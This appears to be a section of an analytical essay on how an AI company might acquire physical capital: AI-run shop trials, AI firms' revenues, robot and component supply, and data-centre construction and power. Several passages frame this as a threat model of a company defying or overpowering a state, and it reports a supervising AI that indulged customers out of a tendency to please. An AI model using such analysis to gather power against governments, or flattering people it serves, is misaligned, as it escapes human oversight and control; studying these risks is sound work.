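The second round went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025). Newer models ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Better tools helped, including a record of what each item had cost, as did a rule that the model must check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second AI, added as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, probably because it was the same underlying model with the same tendency to please. People still filled the shelves, checked purchases and got the system out of bad deals, including an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 US law.

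Andon Labs then had an AI agent run a real shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to the agent, Luna, which runs on Claude, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. Four months' rent is $30,000, so if the loss includes rent, nearly half of it is unrelated to Luna's daily decisions. Those decisions did contribute to other losses, as Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, and let 27 late arrivals pass. One employee, Kaia Rivera, told the New York Times that she has to "boss the boss" more than usual because Luna forgets things.

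Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, runs the café in Stockholm with the same mixture of competence and waste. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. Fortune (2026) reports that it also advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers. But it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the café to make sandwiches. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, according to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded.

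Andon Labs blames the repeated orders on limited memory. A model can take in only so much text at once, and when the record of an old order drops out, the model cannot tell that it placed the order. An ordinary stock list could probably fix this. The oven suggestion is a different kind of mistake, and closer to what would matter in a factory, because the model lacked practical knowledge that every barista had.

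In its first month or so, the café took in about $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on set-up costs. It was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded revenue. AI thinking was still a serious expense for a business this small, whereas in growth theory it is the input that becomes almost free.

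None of these businesses was compared with a similar one run by a person, so nobody knows how much of the loss the AI caused. New cafés often lose money, and a human manager might also have failed with ten customers a day. The tests are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes the systems make. Mona and Luna could do most of a manager's individual tasks, including hiring, which would matter most to a company with plenty of AI and few robots. They were worse at keeping track of a business from week to week and at saying no.

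Stronger models may well fix both faults, as better tools fixed much of what went wrong in the first office shop. But a supply chain would test the models harder than a café does. The Anthropic employees who talked the shopkeeper into discounts were mostly having fun, while a supplier of essential parts would have a lot of money at stake.

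## What AI companies earn and what that money can buy

The simplest way for an AI company to get physical capital is to sell AI services and spend the money on machines and factories. It can do this legally and openly, and AI services are already selling very well.

### Revenue and what is left of it

Companies that grow this fast usually quote a *run rate*, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* takes this figure from the company's filing for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market. Actual revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, according to company figures in Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). At that rate, revenue for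 a full year would be about $68 billion.

OpenAI's revenue figures mostly come from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites one such source for third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the annualized figure at about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had cited unnamed sources for a figure of almost $70 billion, which now looks too high. In October, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a figure of $50 billion and expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also calculate revenue differently, so the gap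 between their revenues is uncertain.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a surplus to spend on factories. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives third-quarter operating losses of $567 million for Anthropic and a reported $10.9 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to a change in the value of convertible notes and similar securities, which cost the company no cash.

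Money for expansion therefore comes from investors. Anthropic expects about $104.8 billion after fees from its IPO and a private share sale, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). It plans to spend the money on running costs, computing, staff and general purposes, and has disclosed no material agreement to buy another company. The full amount could buy about 2% of the $5.4 trillion of physical capital that US manufacturers used in 2022. It is about a tenth of the $1 trillion that Davidson's imaginary company starts with.

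Anthropic's shares are worth far more than its cash. Its market value was about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, so it could in principle pay for a manufacturer worth $130 billion by issuing new shares equal to 10% of its existing ones. The founders would keep control because they jointly direct a single share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). But the manufacturer's owners would have to want Anthropic's shares, whose value is unstable. In early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. A month later, after a fall in technology stocks, they were discussing valuations of $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

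### Compared with a state

The largest technology companies have much more to invest. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon accounts for $220 billion, Alphabet for about $200 billion, Microsoft for $170 billion and Meta for about $140 billion.

The table compares these plans with investment in three countries, and Anthropic's run rate with those countries' tax revenue. The country figures are approximate and are for 2024. Tax revenue includes social security contributions and covers all levels of government. Investment is spending by households, firms and governments on buildings, equipment, software and research.

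| | Tax revenue a year | Anthropic's run rate in comparison | Investment a year | The four companies' plans in comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $7.5 trillion | 1% | $6.3 trillion | 12% |
| Netherlands | $480 billion | 17% | $250 billion | 2.9 times |
| Estonia | $15 billion | 5 times | $11 billion | 66 times |

Both comparisons make the companies look more powerful than they are. A government can direct its tax revenue however it chooses, while Anthropic spends nearly all of its revenue on providing the service and developing new models. The capital spending is split among four rivals and spread around the world. Still, Amazon alone plans to invest almost as much as the Netherlands. Binder uses a narrower measure of investment that excludes software and research. By that measure, the United States invests about $3.9 trillion a year, and the four companies' planned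 spending equals almost a fifth of that.

Anthropic's revenue would take about 60 years to match US taxes if its run rate kept rising by $10 billion a month, but less than three years if it kept rising by 14% a month, as it did in October. Growth is already slowing, from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

Investors may also limit the spending. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in. They would have to borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day in October after it reported slower advertising growth but kept its investment plans, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides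 with slowing growth* (2026).

Much of this money goes into data centres rather than manufacturing machinery. Few of the companies with the most to invest have the best software. Google is the exception, with both a leading model and one of the largest investment budgets.

### Gains that stop inside software

More thinking does not always produce proportionally more finished products, even in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and approve it, and faster coding barely speeds up those steps.

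The result fits the formula for two complementary inputs surprisingly well. If coding and everything else have equal weight, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, as Jones and Tonetti assume, multiplying coding by 2.8 raises output by 30%. The match is partly luck, because the equal weights are an assumption and the 180% increase in coding is the top of a range. Counting releases also doesn't measure any improvement in what each release contains.

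In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their profits, the same share as a year earlier. This is weaker evidence of a stall than it seems, because the figure doesn't reflect the size of the effect. A company whose gain from AI tripled during the year counts the same in both surveys.

Since those studies came out, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released stronger models, and customers are spending heavily. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the twelve months to September. This growth reflects what companies expect from AI, or their willingness to spend money trying it, but it doesn't measure what they have gained.

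### Why a dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of factory

When buyers suddenly want more of something that is slow to make, much of the extra money goes into higher prices. Suppose suppliers increase output by 0.2% for each 1% rise in price. If total spending doubles, the price rises by 78% and output by only 12%.

A single buyer can do better by outbidding others, but this advantage shrinks as its share of purchases grows. In the same market, a company that starts with a tenth of all purchases and doubles its spending gets about 85% more goods, assuming the other buyers spend the same as before. If it starts with half of all purchases, it gets only 43% more. A company trying to acquire a large share of a country's machine tools would therefore pay more for each additional tool as its share grew.

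The memory-chip shortage of 2026 is an example of such a market. Data centres need large amounts of memory, and chipmakers take years to build new plants. High prices pay for those plants, and the shortage eases over a few years.

Sometimes a supplier cannot deliver on time at any price. Microsoft had the money to invest $175 billion in 2026 but cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, because suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity it had ordered. The cut was only about 3%, but builders had already spent years learning to put up data centres quickly. A company ordering a new kind of robot factory could expect longer delays.

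Skilled people are even harder to hire in large numbers. Prometheus, an AI start-up that Jeff Bezos runs with the scientist Vik Bajaj, has about 250 employees and has raised about $14.5 billion, according to 宇航猿's *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* (2026). That is about $58 million per employee. Prometheus may prefer to stay small, but a manufacturer needs many technicians who know its machines. AI could do much of the engineering and give novices instructions, though the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that such advice made novices much more successful.

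### Renting other people's machines

Renting is the fastest way to gain access to physical capital, and Anthropic's business relies on it. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over about a decade, including at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Kahawatungu puts the total for the contracts named in the IPO filing at roughly $637 billion. These contracts let Anthropic use far more computing power than it could have built itself.

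Anthropic rents computing power from other companies. One of them, Google, also owns a large stake in Anthropic and competes with it. Anthropic must pay for much of the capacity it rents whether or not it uses it. A company that planned to defy its government would be in a weak position if its models ran on computers owned by firms that would obey that government.

Anthropic's suppliers are also investing in it. Seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of its stock along with the IPO, including $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia and $500 million from the chipmaker TSMC through an affiliate. Davidson expected companies such as TSMC to demand part of the gains from AI-driven growth, and owning stock is one way to get it. The shares generally carry no votes, so they give the suppliers little control. Their main leverage is still Anthropic's dependence on their chips and data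 centres.

### Buying manufacturers

An AI company that wants its own factories can buy manufacturers. The best-known such plan is connected with Prometheus. In March, Bloomberg's *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Bezos was in talks to raise $100 billion for a fund to buy manufacturers and improve them with AI. El Cronista's *Jeff Bezos redobla su apuesta en IA* describes a holding company with tens of billions of dollars and says its founders held early talks with sovereign wealth funds, including Abu Dhabi's.

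These reports describe talks and no completed purchases. Axios (2026) noted that only SoftBank's Vision Fund had ever raised close to $100 billion privately. Prometheus's founders declined to discuss the fund when the company announced a $41 billion valuation in June, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026). The start-up has since rented a site in Oakland, California, of 100,000 square feet (about 9,300 square metres), the size of one modest factory. JawaPos' *Bezos Bawa Ambisi AI ke Dunia Fisik* (2026) reports that the site is expected to be used for manufacturing.

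A major reason to buy manufacturers is to get their data. Prometheus's founders acknowledge that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data" to train on, and companies in the fund would supply some. Farboodi and colleagues' growth model implies that a lack of such data handicaps a software company without factories. Buying a manufacturer brings its machines, records and experienced staff all at once, though the staff can leave.

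Bezos claims that Prometheus's system can design an analogue chip, a radio or a valve in 12 hours, work that used to take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. Outsiders cannot yet check this, because his space company, Blue Origin, is testing the tools privately. Even if he is right, faster design shortens only one stage of making a product. If a product takes nine months to design and another twelve to test and bring into production, instant design would cut the total from 21 months to 12. Installing the machines to make it would take as long as before.

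### SpaceX, xAI and Tesla

SpaceX took a third route when it bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The combined group makes rockets and satellites, runs the Starlink internet service, develops the Grok models and owns large data centres. It has since bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool. By the end of September 2026, it had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*.

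SpaceX is the closest existing example of an AI developer and an industrial company under one owner. AI brought in $7.6 billion of its $14.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reports that most of the AI revenue came from renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google, whose models have overshadowed SpaceX's own, Grok. SpaceX therefore earns its AI revenue mainly by supplying hardware to companies with better software, which is the reverse of turning a software lead into industrial strength.

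SpaceX is reinvesting the money in similar machines. It spent $19.6 billion on capital projects that quarter, including $16.4 billion on AI. KSL reports that SpaceX expects total capital spending to stay near that level, but The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion* quotes its finance chief as expecting $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter.

A merger with Tesla would give SpaceX car factories and a robotics business. Both companies have set up committees of independent directors to consider it, but they had not agreed on terms when Musk discussed the idea in October. International Business Times' *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal* (2026) values SpaceX at about $2 trillion and Tesla at about $1.5 trillion. No AI company could pay that much in cash, but the committees are discussing an exchange of shares.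 The merger would need approval from both committees, both boards and the holders of at least half of all Tesla shares.

Governments could also object to a merger. Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger* cites a Reuters report that SpaceX's US defence contracts and Tesla's dependence on China could cause regulatory problems. A review would let officials impose conditions before the factories, rockets and data centres had a single owner. However, the directors' committees can also recommend joint ventures, licences or supply agreements. The companies are already developing a chip-making venture, Terafab, together, and Musk is chief executive of both, so they may be able to combine much of their work without merging.

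## Robots and the parts they are made of

An AI company with money and no factories would want robots early on, but it could afford far more of them than the industry now installs in a year. *Industrial robots* are mostly programmable arms fixed to a factory floor. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, valued a year's installations worldwide at a record $16.7 billion in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026). That is about $31,000 for each of the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024. At that price, the $104.8 billion that Anthropic expects to raise by selling shares would pay for more than six years of world installations.

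Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed just over 600,000 that year, but the stock grew by only about 420,000 because many of the new robots replaced old ones. At 9% a year, the stock doubles in eight years. To double it in one year, makers would have to supply more than eight times as many robots as they did in 2025. IFR expects installations to reach only 806,000 in 2029, but that is a forecast of ordinary demand, which could jump if AI made robots much more useful.

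China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, about nine times as many as the United States, and Chinese suppliers made 55% of them. An investor can buy a robot maker outright. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* reports that SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate and a large investor in OpenAI, agreed in October 2025 to buy the robotics division of the Swiss company ABB.

### Who makes humanoids, and who uses them

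A humanoid robot has a human-like body, though not always legs, and can in principle use tools and buildings designed for people. Nobody knows exactly how many there are. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two estimates of world shipments, 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

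IFR's figure for all of 2025 is only about 7,000, but it covers only robots taller than 140 centimetres, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). That excludes the best-selling humanoid, Unitree's G1, which is about 130 centimetres tall. The right total is uncertain, but the research firms agree that shipments more than tripled in a year.

Chinese companies made over 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counts of shipments range from 8,400 to 9,700 for AgiBot and from 5,900 to a little over 7,000 for Unitree. Unitree objects that AgiBot's total includes robots on wheels.

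Few of these robots work in factories. According to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*, 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and data collection, 19% to guiding visitors, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Manufacturing therefore took about 2,800 humanoids in six months, roughly 1% of the number of industrial robots that factories install in that time. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, according to WAM, but "commercial" may include robots that greet shoppers. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, supports the lower estimate. She told Reuters that carmakers were testing single- or double-digit numbers of humanoids per plant, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

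### Targets and deliveries

Tesla has the largest targets but publishes no output figures. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that it began series production of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, in October 2026. Musk had predicted 5,000 robots in 2025, but TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* considers it unlikely that Tesla built that many. His new target is 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*. That is about a million a year, more than all the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025. But cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* quotes him as saying that it will probably take at least a year and that parts of the design are still changing.

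The Fremont line also gives a rough measure of how long it takes to turn a car factory into a robot factory. The last cars came off the old line in early May. Tesla cleared the space in 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, and started making robots about five and a half months after the last car. If Musk meets his target, the line will reach full output about 20 months after the last car. Tesla already had the building and had worked on the robot for years, so a company starting from scratch would probably take longer.

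In 2025 the American start-up Figure announced a plant that could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, but according to WAM it ships far fewer than the Chinese leaders. Unitree's founder spoke in early 2026 of shipping up to 20,000 that year, but the company is well short of that pace, according to the half-year counts.

Forecasters still expect rapid growth. Smart Analytics Global predicts shipments of 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030, while Bank of America predicts 90,000 and 1.2 million. These forecasts imply that shipments would double every 13 to 16 months, not far from Binder's rate for a fully automated economy. Growth that fast is much easier for a new product than for the steel, power stations and machine tools that Binder's figure also covers.

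### What is inside a humanoid

Each main joint needs an *actuator*, which combines a motor with gears or a screw. An early version of Optimus had 28 of them, not counting the hands. Small electric motors turn fast but with little force, so the actuator has to trade speed for force. In a *strain-wave gear*, a common way to do this, an oval hub presses a thin, flexible toothed cup against a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth. Each turn of the hub shifts the cup by only the difference in teeth, so the motor might turn a hundred times to move the joint around once. In a *planetary roller screw*, threaded rollers between a screw and a nut convert the motor's rotation into a strong straight-line push, for example to straighten a knee.

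| Part | Main sources | Price and scarcity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare-earth magnets for motors | China, some from Japan | Cheap per robot, but exports can need a licence |
| Precision gears and screws | Japan, Europe, China | Slow to expand, because they need very accurate grinding |
| Force and touch sensors | Specialist firms in several countries | Cameras are cheap; durable touch sensors are not |
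| Hands | Specialist firms, or the robot maker itself | €110,000 for one research hand in 2022 |
| Battery | China, South Korea, Japan | About $250 for 2.3 kilowatt-hours at car-battery prices |
| Computer | Nvidia, or the robot maker's own design | About $3,500 for Nvidia's 2025 developer kit; needs advanced chips |

The price of the hand comes from *Toward deep automation*, an essay by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. That price includes installation, training and support, and mass production should lower it considerably. Drexler also cites a Chinese company that claims to have used AI in engineering a chess-playing robot arm, cutting the arm's cost to $1,000 from a feared $40,000 or so. But that arm only has to lift chess pieces, while a factory hand has to survive millions of grips. Tesla still treats the hands as the hardest part of its Optimus robot.

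Musk told investors in mid-2026 that Optimus had no existing supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself, according to a transcript on AllMind AI. In September Tesla approved three Chinese companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce components.

### China's hold on the parts

China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets and more than three-quarters of its lithium-ion batteries. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, and for magnets that contain them. Musk said that month that the rule had affected Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes, an assurance that a company building machines to overpower a state could not honestly give.

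In October 2025 China announced controls on more rare earths and some advanced batteries. It then suspended them until 10 November 2026 under a trade truce with the United States. The truce left the April licences in place.

If a humanoid contains about 3 kilograms of these magnets, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes, or 1% to 2% of annual world output. A buyer at that scale needs China's permission more than new mines. A hundred million robots would need 300,000 tonnes, roughly a whole year's world output, which would also require a great deal of new capacity.

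All of this applies to an American company. A Chinese AI company would have nearly the whole supply chain at home, along with a government that could direct or block it.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

In a popular calculation, a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it works day and night.

For a more realistic estimate, let P be the robot's price, h the hours it works each week, w the hourly wage and s its speed compared with a person's. Let v be the number of human supervisors per robot, paid the same wage, and m the weekly cost of maintenance. The payback time in weeks is

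P / [hw(s − v) − m]

Two robot makers have given some evidence about speed and hours. UBTech, another Chinese maker, said in early 2026 that its factory robots were 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks. Figure reported in 2025 that its robots at a BMW car plant had run for about 1,250 hours in eleven months. That averages about 26 hours a week if one robot did all the work, and less per robot if several shared it. The maintenance and supervision figures below are only illustrative. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it unless it states a new one.

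| Assumption | Saving per week | Payback time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human speed, 168 hours a week | $5,040 | 6 weeks |
| 40% of human speed | $2,016 | 15 weeks |
| 26 hours of work a week | $312 | 1.8 years |
| Maintenance at 10% of the price each year | $254 | 2.3 years |
| One supervisor for every ten robots | $176 | 3.3 years |

How quickly a robot pays for itself depends most on how many hours it works. The BMW deployment was a trial that wasn't meant to run around the clock, so its 26 hours a week is probably a poor guide to how much the robots could work. A robot that worked 120 hours a week at 80% of human speed, with the same maintenance and supervision, would pay for itself in about 12 weeks.

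Supervision matters more than the table suggests. IFR notes that current humanoids often need teleoperation. If every robot needs its own operator, the buyer in this example pays $30 an hour for work worth $12. A company in a hurry might accept the loss, but it would still need one person per robot, so the robots would not solve the worker shortage it bought them to address.

### Factories that do not need humanoids

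Most movements in mass production repeat millions of times, and simple machines already perform them faster than any humanoid could. Drexler therefore thinks it is a mistake to imagine a factory full of humanoids building more humanoids.

He imagines a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A company could give the work to 1,000 general-purpose robots, or pass each product along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that make one motion each. Suppose each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast. The chain then costs as much as ten robots and does the work of 10,000, so it produces 1,000 times as much for the money. It would match the robots' cost per product even if it ran at a thousandth of its capacity.

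Drexler's ratios are illustrative and leave out materials, energy and buildings. They also leave out the work of designing 1,000 special devices and making their parts, which he calls a costly bottleneck. He expects AI to design the devices, and computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers to make the parts. Assembling one-off machines would still take human-like skill, but he thinks this matters little because it happens rarely.

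If he is right, a company with superhuman software is in a better position than the humanoid figures imply, because machine design is cognitive labour. It could need far fewer humanoids, and so fewer hands and roller screws. But a company trying to expand within months would be constantly assembling new production lines, so it would often face tasks that are rare in an established factory. Specialised lines also work best when a product's design is settled, and Tesla was still changing Optimus after production began. The most likely arrangement is a mixture of simple machines for repeated motions and people or flexible robots to set up and repair those machines.

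### The work that people still do

The Siemens plant in Amberg, Germany, is among the best examples of high automation. It makes 1,500 versions of the controllers that run industrial machines. The Economist reports that the plant produces about 20 times as much as it did when it opened in 1989, with roughly the same number of workers. Robot arms in glass enclosures weld, cut, assemble and inspect, while workers monitor and control production from computers. At a sister plant in Erlangen, self-driving trolleys carry goods to stations where people and robots work side by side.

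Output per worker at Amberg has therefore doubled about every eight years. That is fast for a factory, but after more than three decades Siemens still needs the workforce. Part of their work is watching screens and deciding what to change, which capable AI could probably take over. Clearing a jammed machine or replacing a worn part is harder to automate.

In the 1980s, General Motors tried to run a plant in Saginaw, Michigan, without people. Its robots could not tell car models apart or fit bumpers, and the company eventually closed the factory. Better cameras and AI would fix many of these problems. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, has already taken robots that used to fit home buttons and reprogrammed them to install microchips.

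### What would show that robots were building robots

Robots have helped make other robots for decades. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, is known for production lines that can run for weeks with nobody present. People still maintain those lines, make many of their parts and build new factories.

The most informative figure would be the human hours needed to make one more robot, including the hours of suppliers, repair crews and builders. If a robot takes 500 hours and a company can find a million workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, it can make 4 million robots a year. If AI and better machines cut this to 50 hours, the same workers can make 40 million. Robots would be building robots without people once output could keep rising while total human hours fell towards zero.

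Outsiders could also check whether robot makers and their suppliers keep a large share of the robots they make, and whether new plants open with equipment built by robots in older plants. The number of robots would also have to keep doubling after makers had used up their spare parts and idle machine tools, because those alone can produce a burst of sales. Tesla plans to send 10,000 to 20,000 of its first robots to an "Optimus Academy", where they will practise tasks and collect training data before any of them work in its factories.

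## Energy and construction

Factories run by robots would need buildings and a lot of electricity. No AI company has built such factories yet, but several have been buying data centres as fast as they can, and outsiders have followed the work closely. These projects are the best evidence of how quickly an AI company can get buildings and power when it will pay almost anything for speed.

It makes sense for companies building data centres to pay more for electricity if this avoids a long delay. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt (MW) US data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of its electricity would cost $441 million.

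### How long a campus takes

| Campus | Power | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1, Memphis (xAI) | About 300 MW after later expansion | 122 days to first operation |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (xAI) | First 200 MW | About 6 months |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas (for OpenAI) | First 147 MW | 13 months |
| The same campus, six of eight buildings | 618 MW | About 27 months |
| Colt, Mumbai | 100 MW | 6 years from buying the land |

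The figures for xAI's two sites come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, as cited in OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2* and Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle had delivered six Abilene buildings by 10 September 2026. The other figures are from Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

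Typical projects take longer than xAI's. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the large campus projects Epoch AI tracks through satellite images and permits take from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the usual time from project approval to running chips at 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude the planning and land permits that come before approval.

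A data center also gets its first power well before its full power. SemiAnalysis thought Colossus 2 could reach a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) three months after its first 200 MW. Epoch AI estimated its power at 946 MW in September 2026, about a year after those first 200 MW. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the site may already have passed a gigawatt, but probably later than SemiAnalysis expected.

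### What the hurry cost

xAI saved most of its time by not putting up a building. According to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory, and xAI says others had told it the job would take 24 months. Colossus 2 began in an existing warehouse. This works for a few sites, but a company that wanted hundreds of factories would soon run out of large empty buildings near a good power supply.

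SynMax's *Data center construction trends 2025 2027*, a review of satellite images of 138 projects, also suggests that how a data center is built affects construction time more than who builds it. Meta had the fastest single project, yet its projects as a group took longer than average. Builders can save more time by assembling electrical and cooling equipment in a factory and delivering it in large pieces. This shortens the work on site but requires enough factory space and staff to make the pieces.

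xAI had more trouble finding electricity than a building. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports that xAI had to bring its computers into use in stages because its power supply lagged behind. To fill the gap, xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In June 2025 lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights group, gave notice that they planned to sue, saying that xAI had installed as many as 35 turbines in Memphis without an air permit. The county health department issued a permit for 15 of them the next month, and Colossus kept running throughout the dispute.

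Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, found from satellite images that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, similarly began installing mobile turbines near Brownsville, Texas, before it had a permit. The permit it received in November allows 35 of them, with about 750 MW of capacity, and eight permanent turbines to replace them later.

Other developers are building campuses without knowing whether they will be allowed to power them. In Shackelford County, Texas, Vantage is putting up all ten buildings of a campus for OpenAI, but the permit for its gas plant covers 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. Anthropic's campus south of Dallas has a permit for about 490 MW of a planned 1.6 GW. Its developer does not intend to connect it to the grid, so most of the campus will have no electricity unless a second permit is granted. Google guaranteed Anthropic's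 lease and power payments, which helped the developer borrow $15 billion.

Developers take these risks partly because the computers cost so much more than the power equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware. A developer can overpay heavily for generators and still make more money overall if the computers start bringing in revenue sooner.

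### From fuel to computer

A gas plant burns fuel in a turbine or engine, which turns a generator. A transformer raises the voltage so that the power lines lose less energy, and other transformers lower it near the servers. The servers turn almost all of the electricity into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. A campus with its own gas plant can do without the long power lines, but it still needs all the other equipment.

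| Step | Approximate wait | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 5 years (2025) | Order backlog |
| Large transformer | 2 to 3 years (2025) | Order backlog |
| Cooling equipment | Often under a year (2025) | Order backlog |
| Air permit for a gas plant in Texas | Months | Permit |
| Grid connection in Texas | Study results due April 2027 for the first group, then construction | Studies, permits and new lines |
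| Grid connection in Britain | About 3 years in Scotland, 5 or more elsewhere | Studies, permits and new lines |
| Concrete foundations | About 4 weeks to reach design strength | Physical |

Demand for turbines, transformers and cooling equipment has kept growing since 2025, so the waits may now be longer. UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas* reports a recent deal that is consistent with the turbine figure, in which Chevron will supply Microsoft with 2.67 GW from an off-grid gas plant starting in 2028.

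A rich company can partly avoid an order backlog by paying another customer for its earlier place in the queue or by buying used equipment. As with machine tools, this works less well as the company's share of all purchases grows.

Regulatory review can also delay power lines. In *ERCOT Report Card & 765-kV News*, a newsletter that campaigns for electricity customers, Isaac describes a planned Texas line of nearly 200 miles that is on hold. Administrative judges had recommended against it, and according to a landowner, they found that the utilities had not shown a need for it. The state's utility commission has asked for more analysis and set no date for a decision.

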